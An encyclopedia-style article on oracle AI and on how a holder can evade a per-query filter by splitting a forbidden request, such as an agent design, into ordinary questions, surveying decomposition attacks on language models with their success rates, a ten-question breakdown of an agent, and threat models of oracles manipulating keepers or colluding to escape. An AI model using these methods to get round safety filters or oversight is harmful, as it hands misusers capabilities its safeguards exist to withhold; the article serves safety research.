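# Assembling a forbidden agent design from many harmless-looking questions to an AI

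## Question-answering AI and the ban on asking it for an agent

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. The proposal responds to the worry that a machine much more capable than people would have great power over the future and might have flawed goals. Limiting the machine to answering questions removes most of its means of acting. The holder, the person or organisation that can question the oracle and use its answers, decides what happens next.

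The holder of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still ask it to design a machine that acts. The supplier may forbid that request and check every question against the ban, but the holder may then ask for the parts of the design one at a time, in questions that look ordinary, and combine the answers. The ban is hard to enforce because programmers ask about many of these parts every day.

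### Why answers looked safer than actions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) reviewed and criticised various methods of controlling an oracle. They concluded that this limited form of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but is still potentially dangerous.

One argument for oracles is that their goals may be easier to specify. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (2005) compared two instructions that a builder might try to write. One tells the machine to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources, and to print ten pages. The other tells it to remake the world in accordance with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The first seems easier to specify, which Bostrom called a potential advantage,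 though he added that he had no settled opinion on the matter.

A machine that can only output text is also easier to contain than a genie with robots or bank accounts. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted advanced AI into "castes", which include the oracle, the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. In *Superintelligence 15*, her summary of the chapter for a reading group, Katja Grace (2014) writes that anyone who wants to confine a genie strongly might do better to deny it access to such resources and ask it for blueprints. People can then inspect a blueprint before they build anything. This sacrifices some speed and convenience, but Bostrom thought the loss small compared with the gain in safety.

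Steven Byrnes (2019) argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that a rule allowing a general AI to do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple and that outside auditors have at least a chance of verifying it, while rules about how cautious an agent must be are blurry by comparison. He also expected a technical barrier to misuse. A rogue employee could strip out the code that makes a well-behaved agent ask permission, but turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would take more work. He did not think this barrier was very high, and wrote that its height probably depends on how builders construct the oracle and control access to it. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

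Most objections in this literature concern an oracle that works against its users. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimisation process that does not share its users' values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". In one version of this worry, from pedrochaves and colleagues, a machine built to hold correct beliefs might seize matter and energy to compute better ones. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argued that even an oracle in a perfect box can affect the world through the content of its answers and might talk its keepers into releasing it.

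Even fully solving these problems would not close the gap in the ban on agents. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, mentions the gap in passing when it says that owners could use oracles in selfish or destructive ways and that the answers might themselves be dangerous.

### Asking an oracle for something that is not an oracle

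The point is about as old as the proposal. In the 2005 exchange, Michael Wilson thought it hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available. He expected it wouldn't be long "before some fool asks one how to build a seed AI" (a system that goes on to improve its own design) that would serve the asker's personal goals. He did think that an oracle used in secret by careful researchers would reduce risk on balance. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that those who could ask would be very powerful and that the right to ask would have to be limited.

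By 2014 Bostrom had generalized the point, arguing that each caste of AI can imitate the others. A genie that receives only questions behaves as an oracle, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or print the source code for a genie. Grace notes that the castes therefore have mostly equivalent capabilities in the long run, because people can use one to make another. Restricting an AI to answers puts a person between the machine and the world, which adds some delay and a chance to look before building, but it does not limit what the person can eventually build.

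Several writers count this in the oracle's favour. Bostrom proposed asking the oracle how best to proceed with more ambitious AI, because it seems better to get a superintelligence's advice about an action first than to launch a world-transforming system and hope. Byrnes similarly suggested asking an oracle how to design a safe agent. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute invited LessWrong readers to propose questions. One commenter replied that a single well-behaved oracle does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, so the questions worth asking are how to stop such a system and how to build a friendly one, and it matters whether people can safely ask those questions "and any sub-questions". A second commenter wanted to ask how to write a friendly AI, provided one could trust the answer. A third objected to the whole exercise because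 a question's safety depends on the oracle's design, the information it has, the containment around it and what people do with the answer.

A flat ban on questions about designing agents conflicts with these hopes, because it also blocks advice on designing safe ones. If the supplier allows that advice, someone could misuse it, like the rogue employee in Byrnes's own example, who takes a safe design and deletes the part that asks permission. Bostrom offered the partial defence that an unwise asker without an oracle would presumably build an unsafe system directly. That defence applies only to askers who could have managed alone, whereas the ban is meant to stop a holder who lacks some piece of knowledge and would get it from the oracle.

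The temptation is plausible. Byrnes wrote his post in reply to a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, who argued that there will always be an economic incentive to build agents because they will do more than oracles, and do it better and faster.

### What an agent design contains

An agent, for the purpose of such a ban, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings without approval of each step. Byrnes uses the word more broadly, for any AI that does more than answer. When a reader asked him whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would cross the line if it could phone a hospital on request, he said it would. The narrower definition excludes Siri because the user orders each call. It covers the systems that the oracle proposal was mainly meant to avoid, which keep going on their own.

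An agent design is a specification complete enough for its holder to build and run an agent. Whether a set of answers amounts to a design depends on who has them, because a description that an experienced engineering team could turn into a working system in a week may be useless to a beginner. For current software agents, the specification has to settle the following.

| Part | What the design has to settle |
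|---|---|
| Model | Which AI model chooses each action, and how the program reaches it |
| Goal | What the agent should bring about, in a form the model can use, and when it should stop |
| Planning | How the agent breaks the goal into steps and revises them after a failure |
| Memory | What the agent records, where it keeps the record and what it reads back |
| Tool connections | Which programs, accounts or machines the agent can operate, and with what permissions |
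| Control loop | The program that calls the model, carries out its choice and calls it again |
| Testing | How the holder finds out whether the agent works, and what goes wrong when it does not |
| Training method (new agents only) | How the holder adjusts a model until it acts well over many steps |
| Environments (new agents only) | The simulated or real settings in which the model practises, and how a program scores it there |
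| Hardware (new agents only) | The computers that training needs, and how to run them together |

The control loop turns a model that produces text into a system that acts. In an agent that manages a shop's stock, for example, the loop sends the model the goal, the relevant part of the memory and the latest stock figures. The model returns a next step, such as an order for forty boxes of paper. The loop sends the order to the supplier's website through a tool connection, writes the result into memory and calls the model again with the new situation. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Without the loop, the model would print a recommendation and stop.

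### Three levels of design

The simplest agent design is a loop around an existing model. The holder already has access to a capable model and needs only the components in the first seven rows of the table, most of which are ordinary software. The oracle itself could serve as the component in the first row. The holder's program might describe the situation to the oracle, extract the next step from the answer and carry out that step before anyone has looked at it. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the oracle and the program together would be an agent. One reply to Byrnes raised a related doubt about his bright line, that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice.

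A newly trained agent requires much more. The holder has to produce or adapt the model itself, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards higher scores. This takes practice environments, scoring rules that the model cannot satisfy through unintended shortcuts, and large amounts of computing power. Answers can explain all of this but cannot supply the computers. A holder may therefore have a complete written specification but be unable to carry it out, and by the definition above, that holder does not yet have an agent design.

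A new architecture beyond human understanding is the level furthest from present practice. Wilson's seed AI and Bostrom's source code for a genie are closer to this level than to the others, since both writers had in mind an oracle much more intelligent than its users. The table is of little help here because nobody can say in advance what the rows would be. A holder who cannot name the parts needs the oracle's help to divide the request, and cannot check the assembled result by reading it. Bostrom pointed to a further danger that does not require the oracle to deceive anyone. The machine may find a design that meets the stated criterion in a way the user never intended, and the harm follows when the user builds it. Splitting up the first kind of design successfully would be only weak evidence that this kind could be split up too.

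### The filter and its opponent

A per-query filter allows or blocks a question, or its answer, based on that exchange alone. Engineers also call it stateless, because it keeps no record of earlier exchanges. The filter might be a list of forbidden subjects, a second model that classifies the text, or a human reviewer who sees one exchange at a time. Bostrom considered a more ambitious safeguard, an oracle that refuses whenever it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences. In principle, that prediction could take into account who is asking and what they already know, whereas a per-query filter uses only the text of the current exchange.

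Exchanges that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same difficulty in a related problem, where an oracle's builders let it choose only from a list of safe answers. Suppose the builders trust any message of up to five bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might run two oracles and ask each for half of the answer. Every answer on the list is safe, yet some pair of answers may be dangerous, and two oracles that both have the goal of escaping could collude to produce that pair. With a forbidden design, the oracle needs no such goal, because its holder combines the answers.

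The question is whether a per-query filter can stop a capable holder who splits the request. A capable holder knows enough engineering to name most of the parts, notice when an answer is wrong and make the pieces work together. Two assumptions, one about the oracle and one about the filter, distinguish this question from related ones.

Assuming that the oracle answers truthfully is generous, as the limits of Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" suggest. That oracle gets a reward only on the rare occasions when a mechanism hides its answer from everyone and an automatic system later scores the answer against events, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But the scheme works only for questions whose outcome the automatic system can measure. Scoring an agent design would seem to require building and running the agent, which the ban should prevent. Assuming truthfulness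 gives the filter its hardest case, because the holder gets good parts whenever the filter lets the questions through.

Someone other than the holder runs the filter. In the natural case, a company keeps the oracle on its own computers, and the holder is a customer who asks it questions through an account. The holder can choose what to ask but cannot alter or switch off the filter. A government or an AI laboratory with its own oracle might run the filter itself. It could then remove the filter, so restraining it would require other kinds of controls.

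## Splitting a design into ordinary questions and joining the answers

Researchers use the term decomposition for splitting a forbidden request into questions that a filter would allow, getting each one answered, and joining the answers.

### Who splits, who answers and who assembles

The oracle only answers the questions. It isn't told what project they belong to, and every answer it gives may be honest and correct. The holder splits the design into questions and assembles the answers, because both steps require knowing the forbidden goal, and the ban would apply if the holder explained that goal to the oracle.

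Software can do the holder's part. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as an algorithm for two language models (AI models that produce text). The attacker's model splits the forbidden question into several smaller ones, each of which must make sense on its own. These go to a larger model that has filters on both the questions it receives and the answers it gives. The attacker's model extracts anything relevant to the forbidden question from each reply and adds it to a record, which it uses to write the next round of smaller questions. After a fixed number of rounds, it answers the original question from the record.

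Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, explain why an attacker would want two models. A weak model running on the attacker's own computer will help with anything but lacks the knowledge to answer harmful questions that a strong commercial model could answer but refuses. In their experiments, a small, freely downloadable model split the task into questions and assembled the answers, which came from models such as GPT-5. On its own, the small model scored close to random guessing on the test questions, and the most cautious strong models refused almost all of them.

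A capable holder should be better at splitting the design than that small model. An engineering team knows what it wants to build, remembers every earlier answer and can try out the result. It can also write some parts itself, so it needs to ask the oracle fewer questions.

### An agent design as ten ordinary questions

In the example of the agent that manages a shop's stock, the holder needs the ten parts in the previous section's table, or only the first seven if the agent runs on an existing model. For each part, there is a question that people with no forbidden project also ask.

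| Part | An ordinary question about it | Who asks it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How does a program send text to a language model and read the reply? | Web developers adding a chat window to a site |
| Goal | How should written instructions state when a task is finished? | Office managers writing procedures for new staff |
| Planning | How does scheduling software rearrange the remaining jobs after one of them fails? | Students of logistics |
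| Memory | How can a program store notes so that it finds the relevant ones later? | Developers of note-taking and search software |
| Tool connections | How does a program place an order on a supplier's website with limited permissions? | Engineers at online shops |
| Control loop | How does a program repeat a step until a condition holds, and give up after a set number of attempts? | First-year programming students |
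| Testing | How can a tester imitate a supplier whose website has stopped responding? | Software testers |
| Training method | How does reinforcement learning use scores to adjust a model? | Students of machine learning |
| Environments | How does one build a simulated warehouse and score what happens in it? | Robotics researchers |
| Hardware | How do several computers share the training of one model? | Staff who run university computing clusters |

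A matched benign request is an ordinary user's question that asks for the same thing as one of the holder's questions. Every row above has one, and in some rows the student and the holder might type the same sentence.

The ten answers, even together, are not an agent design. None of them includes the step of feeding the model's output straight into the tool connection without anyone checking it first, so the holder has to add it. For the shop agent, this takes a short program that an experienced programmer can write without help.

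The example also makes the holder's task look a little easier than it is. Its general questions would get general answers, and a real project needs follow-up questions about a particular supplier's website or error message. But programmers routinely ask such questions, and most of them concern a web page, a file or a database rather than anything specific to agents.

### Few telltale ingredients

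Some forbidden projects involve recognisable materials, such as the chemicals in an explosive or a named pathogen, so a filter can search for those words. Even then, the individual questions can look lawful. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of these questions was about how to build a bomb, though all three concerned explosives or ammunition.

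In another case from the same paper, the requests lack even that common thread. Fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. A fraudster's request for a cover letter looks like any other applicant's, because the offence lies in who sends the letter and why.

Agent designs are closer to the job fraud than to the bomb, because their parts are general-purpose software. This is an inference, since Brown and colleagues tested biology and cyber-security questions, not agent designs. A loop that retries a failed download and a loop that lets a model run a shop have the same structure, and they differ in what the programmer connects to them. Companies also openly build software agents for customer service or programming, so even the word "agent" in a question is weak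 evidence of a forbidden design.

The last row of the table is a partial exception. Many people ask how to share a training job between eight processors, but few ask how to keep ten thousand busy for a month. Engineers at AI companies and cloud providers still ask that same question for benign reasons, but the group of people who ask it is small enough that a supplier could get to know them.

### What has to go right

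The holder ends up with something that works only if they know what to ask, each question stands alone, the answers fit together, and they can find the errors.

Knowing which parts to ask about takes expertise, which is easy to underrate because experts use it without effort. A beginner who has never heard of permissions will not ask about them, and the other nine answers may not show that a tenth is missing. For software agents, this expertise is widely available in textbooks and public code, which is why the table above was easy to fill.

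A question stands alone if somebody can answer it without knowing the larger task. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment that shows the value of such questions in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. One player later recalled making the most progress when the notes named a clear next step. For a problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading.

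Some work is hard to split into ordinary questions. The player gave the example of finding a bug, which often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

The less a question reveals about the design, the less well its answer will fit with the others. If the holder asks only how a program can store notes, the answer will suit programs in general and this one only roughly. If the holder adds that a model will read the notes before it chooses its next action, the answer will suit the agent much better, but the question now describes part of an agent. Engineers reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what each part takes in and passes on, so that the context fits into a line or two.

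The relay's longest chain ran to 41 players and made substantial progress on its problem, but one line of the code treated the first digit of a number wrongly, and nobody found the error. Goldhaber and Evans think that it probably contributed to the failure, and that ten minutes was too little time to find it in a program of that size. A holder who stays with a project for months does not have this time limit, but will have much the same difficulty finding an error in an answer they accepted without understanding it.

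### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a design has 20 parts, all of which must be right, and the holder has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the holder will get the whole design wrong about 64% of the time.

If the holder can recognise a right answer, asking again after each wrong one greatly raises the chance of success. With up to three independent tries per part, the holder fails on a part only if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1 in 8,000. The chance of getting all 20 parts right rises to 99.75%. This takes at most 60 questions instead of 20, and only about 21 on average.

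A holder who cannot recognise a right answer can still compare answers with each other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a voting rule in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each try is right with probability p, and all wrong tries agree on a single rival answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

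pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, this gives 99.985% per part and 99.7% for 20 parts, with about 3.3 tries per part on average. So voting can do nearly as well as checking. The rule works only if p is above one half. Below that, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

The next table compares these cases with some less favourable ones. All of them assume 20 parts and a 5% error rate on each try.

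| Arrangement | Chance that all 20 parts are right |
|---|---|
| One try per part | 36% |
| Three tries, and a check that catches every error | 99.75% |
| Votes until one answer leads by three | 99.7% |
| Three tries, and the majority wins | 86% |
| Three tries, and a check that misses one error in five | 81% |
| Three tries and a perfect check, but two of the five percentage points of error affect every try alike | 67% |

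The bottom row matters most for an oracle. If the oracle answers truthfully, as the hardest case for the filter assumes, many of the remaining errors start with the holder. The question may have left out a detail or relied on a mistaken idea of what the part should do, so the oracle gives a true answer to the wrong question. Repeating the question corrects random slips, but it doesn't correct this error because the oracle is still answering the wrong question.

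Meyerson and colleagues found shared errors even in the very uniform task they chose. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full run of over a million steps, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The team reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

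Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is rarely possible in design work. In a puzzle, two tries can be compared by the move they name. But two competent proposals for an agent's memory will differ in dozens of details, and both may be right, or each may be right only when combined with a particular kind of planning. In design work, the holder therefore has to build the part and test it.

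Testing can also miss faults. Parts that work alone may fail when combined, which tests of single parts won't reveal. Short trials can miss rare faults. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in a hundred steps will get through a ten-step trial about 90% of the time, and the holder may discover the fault only after letting it run. A test also measures only what the holder thought to measure. A stock-ordering agent may keep the shelves full during the trial by ordering at any price, and a holder who checked only the shelves would call it a success.

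### What workers can do with a fragment

The same technique was proposed earlier as a way to make AI safe. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a hard intellectual problem by repeatedly dividing it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the whole problem. Its supporters hoped to build very capable systems from many small pieces of work that people could inspect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised form in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of that person, who can consult further copies. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, the person might ask for three lemmas (smaller results that would help to prove it), and the copy who receives one of them might ask for three smaller ones. This works only if the questions get easier at each step. If every copy just passes the question on, the consultations never end and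 the question is never answered.

Experiments have given very different results, depending on the task. In Goldhaber and Evans's relay, the players started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The players were new to this way of working, and because there were so many problems, only 25 had chains of more than five people. Still, the result suggests that inexperienced people are bad at dividing a problem while they are trying to understand it.

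Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested whether people could check an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting statements and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the review or the other steps, and the claim counted as true only if participants found every step sound.

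The participants did no better than chance without an argument. The method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly with two-level arguments and 55% with the claims alone. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument, and other reasonable settings gave between 55% and 67%. This is at best weak evidence that piecemeal checking works.

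Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims as true, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. People who see only part of a text can judge what it says but have trouble noticing what was left out. In one example, an expert had claimed that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the facts that showed they were older were scattered through the review and did not fit into a short quotation.

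At the other extreme, MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading language models, when asked for the whole sequence, succeed with five or six disks but fail completely with more. MAKER used a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. With voting at every step, the system made no errors.

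Splitting the task into single moves was essential to this. According to the team's analysis, the expected cost of an error-free solution grows only slightly faster than the number of steps if each request covers one step. If each request covers several, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per request, because long sequences rarely match exactly and the votes are spread over many different answers. Small steps also helped in an older experiment without voting. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solved 66% of simple nested sums in steps and 15% directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 2%, since one wrong step spoils the result. Splitting can also lower accuracy where a model would have answered the whole question directly.

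The puzzle is unusually easy to split into fragments. The next move depends only on the present position and the last move, which fit into a few lines. Each step has one right answer, and a correct sequence of steps is a correct solution. In the film reviews, by contrast, the evidence was spread over the text, reasonable people disagreed about single steps, and plausible steps could support a false conclusion.

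The design of an agent built around an existing model is only partly suited to splitting into separate questions. The agent's parts exchange small, definite things, such as a stock figure or an order, which makes splitting easier. But its behaviour over a long period depends on how all the parts work together, and an agent that pursues its goal sensibly at every step may still spend the month's budget by the tenth.

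In the relay and in Ought's study, everybody worked with a fragment or with very little time. When a holder splits a design, only the oracle works with fragments. The holder sees every question and answer and can go back to fix answers that don't fit together. The human experiments therefore make decomposition look harder than it would be for a capable holder. They are a better guide to how a holder who cannot follow the answers would fare.

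Meyerson and colleagues regard each worker's narrow view as a safety benefit, because a model with a small, well-defined task is easier to confine and audit and has less opportunity to collude. That argument assumes that whoever assigns the tasks has good intentions. If that person wants something forbidden, the narrow view also keeps the model from recognising what it is contributing to.

### The missing plan

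The strongest objection to decomposition is that the holder must know roughly how a design breaks down before splitting it into questions. If the design is beyond human understanding, no human knows this. The holder must then ask the oracle for the breakdown of a forbidden design, which is a request the filter can recognise. On this view, decomposition can help a holder collect details but never get the central idea.

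MAKER's success does not answer this objection. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (following it), and they tested only execution. They decided in advance what counted as a step and put the strategy into every request. Language models often propose the same strategy when they aren't given one, so the insight was readily available in this case. The team also tried a more general version, in which separate calls to the model are used to propose ways to split a task in two and to vote on the proposals. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people have known for centuries how to break that down. The team writes that the central question for the method is whether there are important problems for which no workable division can be found.

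The person asking does not need the whole plan at the start, because earlier answers can guide later questions. Someone learning an unfamiliar subject begins with an elementary question, learns some terms from the answer and uses them to ask a better one. In the algorithm by Glukhov and colleagues, each round of questions starts from the record of earlier answers.

Brown and colleagues provide some evidence that asking good questions takes less knowledge than answering them. They trained the small model to ask better sub-questions, although it still lacked the knowledge to solve the tasks. The share of tasks that the pair got right rose from 52% to 69% when OpenAI's o3 answered the sub-questions, and from 45% to 51% when GPT-5 did. It did not rise with o3-mini, which answered most of the forbidden questions directly anyway. The gap between the small model and GPT-5 is a rough analogy for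 the gap between a person and a much more capable oracle.

The analogy has limits. The tasks were multiple-choice, so the small model only had to pick the right answer from a list, which a holder who wants a new kind of mind doesn't have. The researchers also kept only questions on which several strong models agreed, so the knowledge already existed in a settled form. And the small model had learned at least the vocabulary of biology, from the same kind of text the larger one was trained on.

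The reply also depends on feedback. Suppose the holder needs ten rounds of questions, and each round suggests five plausible directions, one of which is right. If the holder can test the directions after every round, at most 50 trials are enough. If the holder can only test whole paths, it could take up to 5 to the power of 10 trials, almost ten million. So the holder needs some way to tell whether the partial result is improving.

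The holder can get such feedback in two ways. The first is to understand the answers. In that case the holder has learned the subject from the oracle, and the design was only beyond what people knew before, not beyond human understanding. The second is to measure whether the design works without understanding the answers. Companies already do something similar with AI models. They choose between training methods largely by measuring the results, though nobody can fully explain the inner workings of the models they train.

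### The three levels of design

The plan for a loop around an existing model is public, and the table of ten questions roughly outlines it, so lacking a plan is not an obstacle. The holder can run the program after each change, so feedback takes minutes and costs little, and most questions stand alone. A capable holder meets all four conditions. But the uplift, meaning how much better the holder does with the oracle's answers than without them, may be small, because such a holder could build the loop from public sources. The exception is a holder who uses the oracle as the model inside the loop, since its answers then supply the agent's abilities as well as the code for the loop.

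A newly trained agent is a harder case. The outline of the plan is public, but much of what makes training succeed comes from experience, such as knowing which practice tasks to use in which order, or how to notice early that a scoring rule has a loophole. Someone without that experience has an incomplete plan. Earlier answers can fill many of the gaps, since machine-learning students often ask an AI for the likely causes of a training problem, and a researcher asking the same thing looks no different.

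The main obstacle at this level is getting feedback on whether the answers work. The parts depend on each other, so a scoring rule that works with one practice environment may fail with another, and some faults appear only when the model trains at full size. Trying each part three times takes far more computing when each try is a training run rather than a question. Small trial runs reduce the computing needed, but they can't reveal the faults that appear only at full size. Decomposition probably works here for an organisation that already has computers and experienced staff. It helps an individual much less, because they could get every answer and still be unable to test them.

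The objection still mostly holds for an architecture beyond human understanding, because a holder who cannot list the parts cannot tell a missing part from an unnecessary one. Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence in ordinary English arguments about films. A holder joining fragments of such a design would have to notice gaps in something far less familiar.

Small steps might still lead to a system that no one could have planned, if the holder can measure the result of each step. The holder could ask the oracle for an improvement to a known design, test it, ask for the next one, and continue for many rounds. Nobody has shown that such a path exists, or that every question along it would look ordinary.

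## What has been measured on language models

Researchers have tested decomposition on forbidden tasks in biology, chemistry, computer crime and similar fields. No experiment described here tested requests for an agent design, so applying the results to such designs is an inference.

### Pairing a weak model with a strong one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that rarely refuses. They argued that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful part, so the strong model can do the first and the weaker model the second.

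In the first experiment, the task was to write programs with a deliberate security flaw, which somebody might slip into a public software project and exploit later. There were 300 tasks, made from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the program did its job and contained the flaw. Together, the two models succeeded on 43% of the tasks. Alone, Llama succeeded on 2%, and Opus on none because it refused.

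To check that the strong model made the difference, the team also had Llama do both steps itself. It reached 3.3%, so splitting the work was not enough without Opus's code. Pairing Llama with Opus produced the largest gain, however. Mistral 7B, another downloadable model, went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25% to 31%.

A second experiment used 130 hacking tasks that have no obvious way to be split into parts. Mixtral generated three harmless tasks that resembled the forbidden one, Opus solved them, and Mixtral used the solutions as worked examples. The success rate rose from 11% to 22%. This is a looser kind of decomposition than in the shop example, because the strong model supplies examples to imitate, not parts of the solution.

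Both experiments relied on language models for the verdicts as well as the tasks, which Opus wrote. Some members of the team found it hard to judge the code without AI help. In an experiment with explicit images, the researchers avoided part of this problem by labelling the images themselves without knowing which method had produced them. For images of people in unrealistic settings, neither image model succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 30% of the time. Brown and colleagues objected to the code experiments because newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the published example tasks when asked directly, so nobody would need to split them.

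### How far the answers raise an attacker's confidence

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage, meaning how far the answers raise the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from a collection called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and kept those that a safety filter flagged. For each question, they recorded the probability that the attacker's model gave to the correct option before the attack (p₀) and after it (p₁). The leakage score is

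p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Multiplying by p₁ keeps increases between tiny probabilities from adding much to the score. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. The score can exceed one, so it is not a probability or a share of questions. An attacker who starts at 25% scores 0.43 by reaching about 55%, and 0.95 by reaching about 81%.

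The comparison was with PAIR, a jailbreaking method that uses a second model to rewrite a request until the target model answers something it would otherwise refuse. Each attack could use only a few exchanges, typically six.

| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage by decomposition | Leakage by jailbreak | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
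| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition did better in every row, but the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. Decomposition also set off the filters less often. With Mistral in biology, the filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

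For the version published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues expanded the experiment to 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cyber-security questions, with four answering models and three attacking ones. Decomposition again gave more information on average than the jailbreak. One answering model had gone through "unlearning", training that aims to remove hazardous knowledge. It answered 44% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 82% for the original model, but decomposition remained about as effective against it. A possible reason is that sub-questions ask for background knowledge, which this training may leave in place.

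These experiments have a weakness as a test of forbidden requests, because a strong model may still answer a question that a filter flags. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so someone with access to those models could have asked the questions directly.

### Fifty questions that strong models refuse

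Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question only if three strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and small models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions.

Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting refusals as wrong. Both decomposition columns use Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from the previous section. For the last column, it was first trained on harmless examples to ask better sub-questions.

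| Answering model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition, untrained | Decomposition, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

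Decomposition helped most with the models that refused most. It raised the share of answers obtained from GPT-5 from 1.3% to 50.6%, but from o3-mini only from 77.7% to 81.2%, since that model already gave most of the answers when asked directly. Jailbreaks worked as well as decomposition or better on four of the seven models. On GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best, their rate was less than half that of decomposition.

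The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what the attacker gained, because an attacker who gets only refusals can still guess among the four options and be right 25% of the time. The small model scored 28% to 33% when it answered its own sub-questions, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. If the attacker knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, then s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.506, which gives s = 0.34. By this rough estimate, decomposition obtained the answer to about one question in three.

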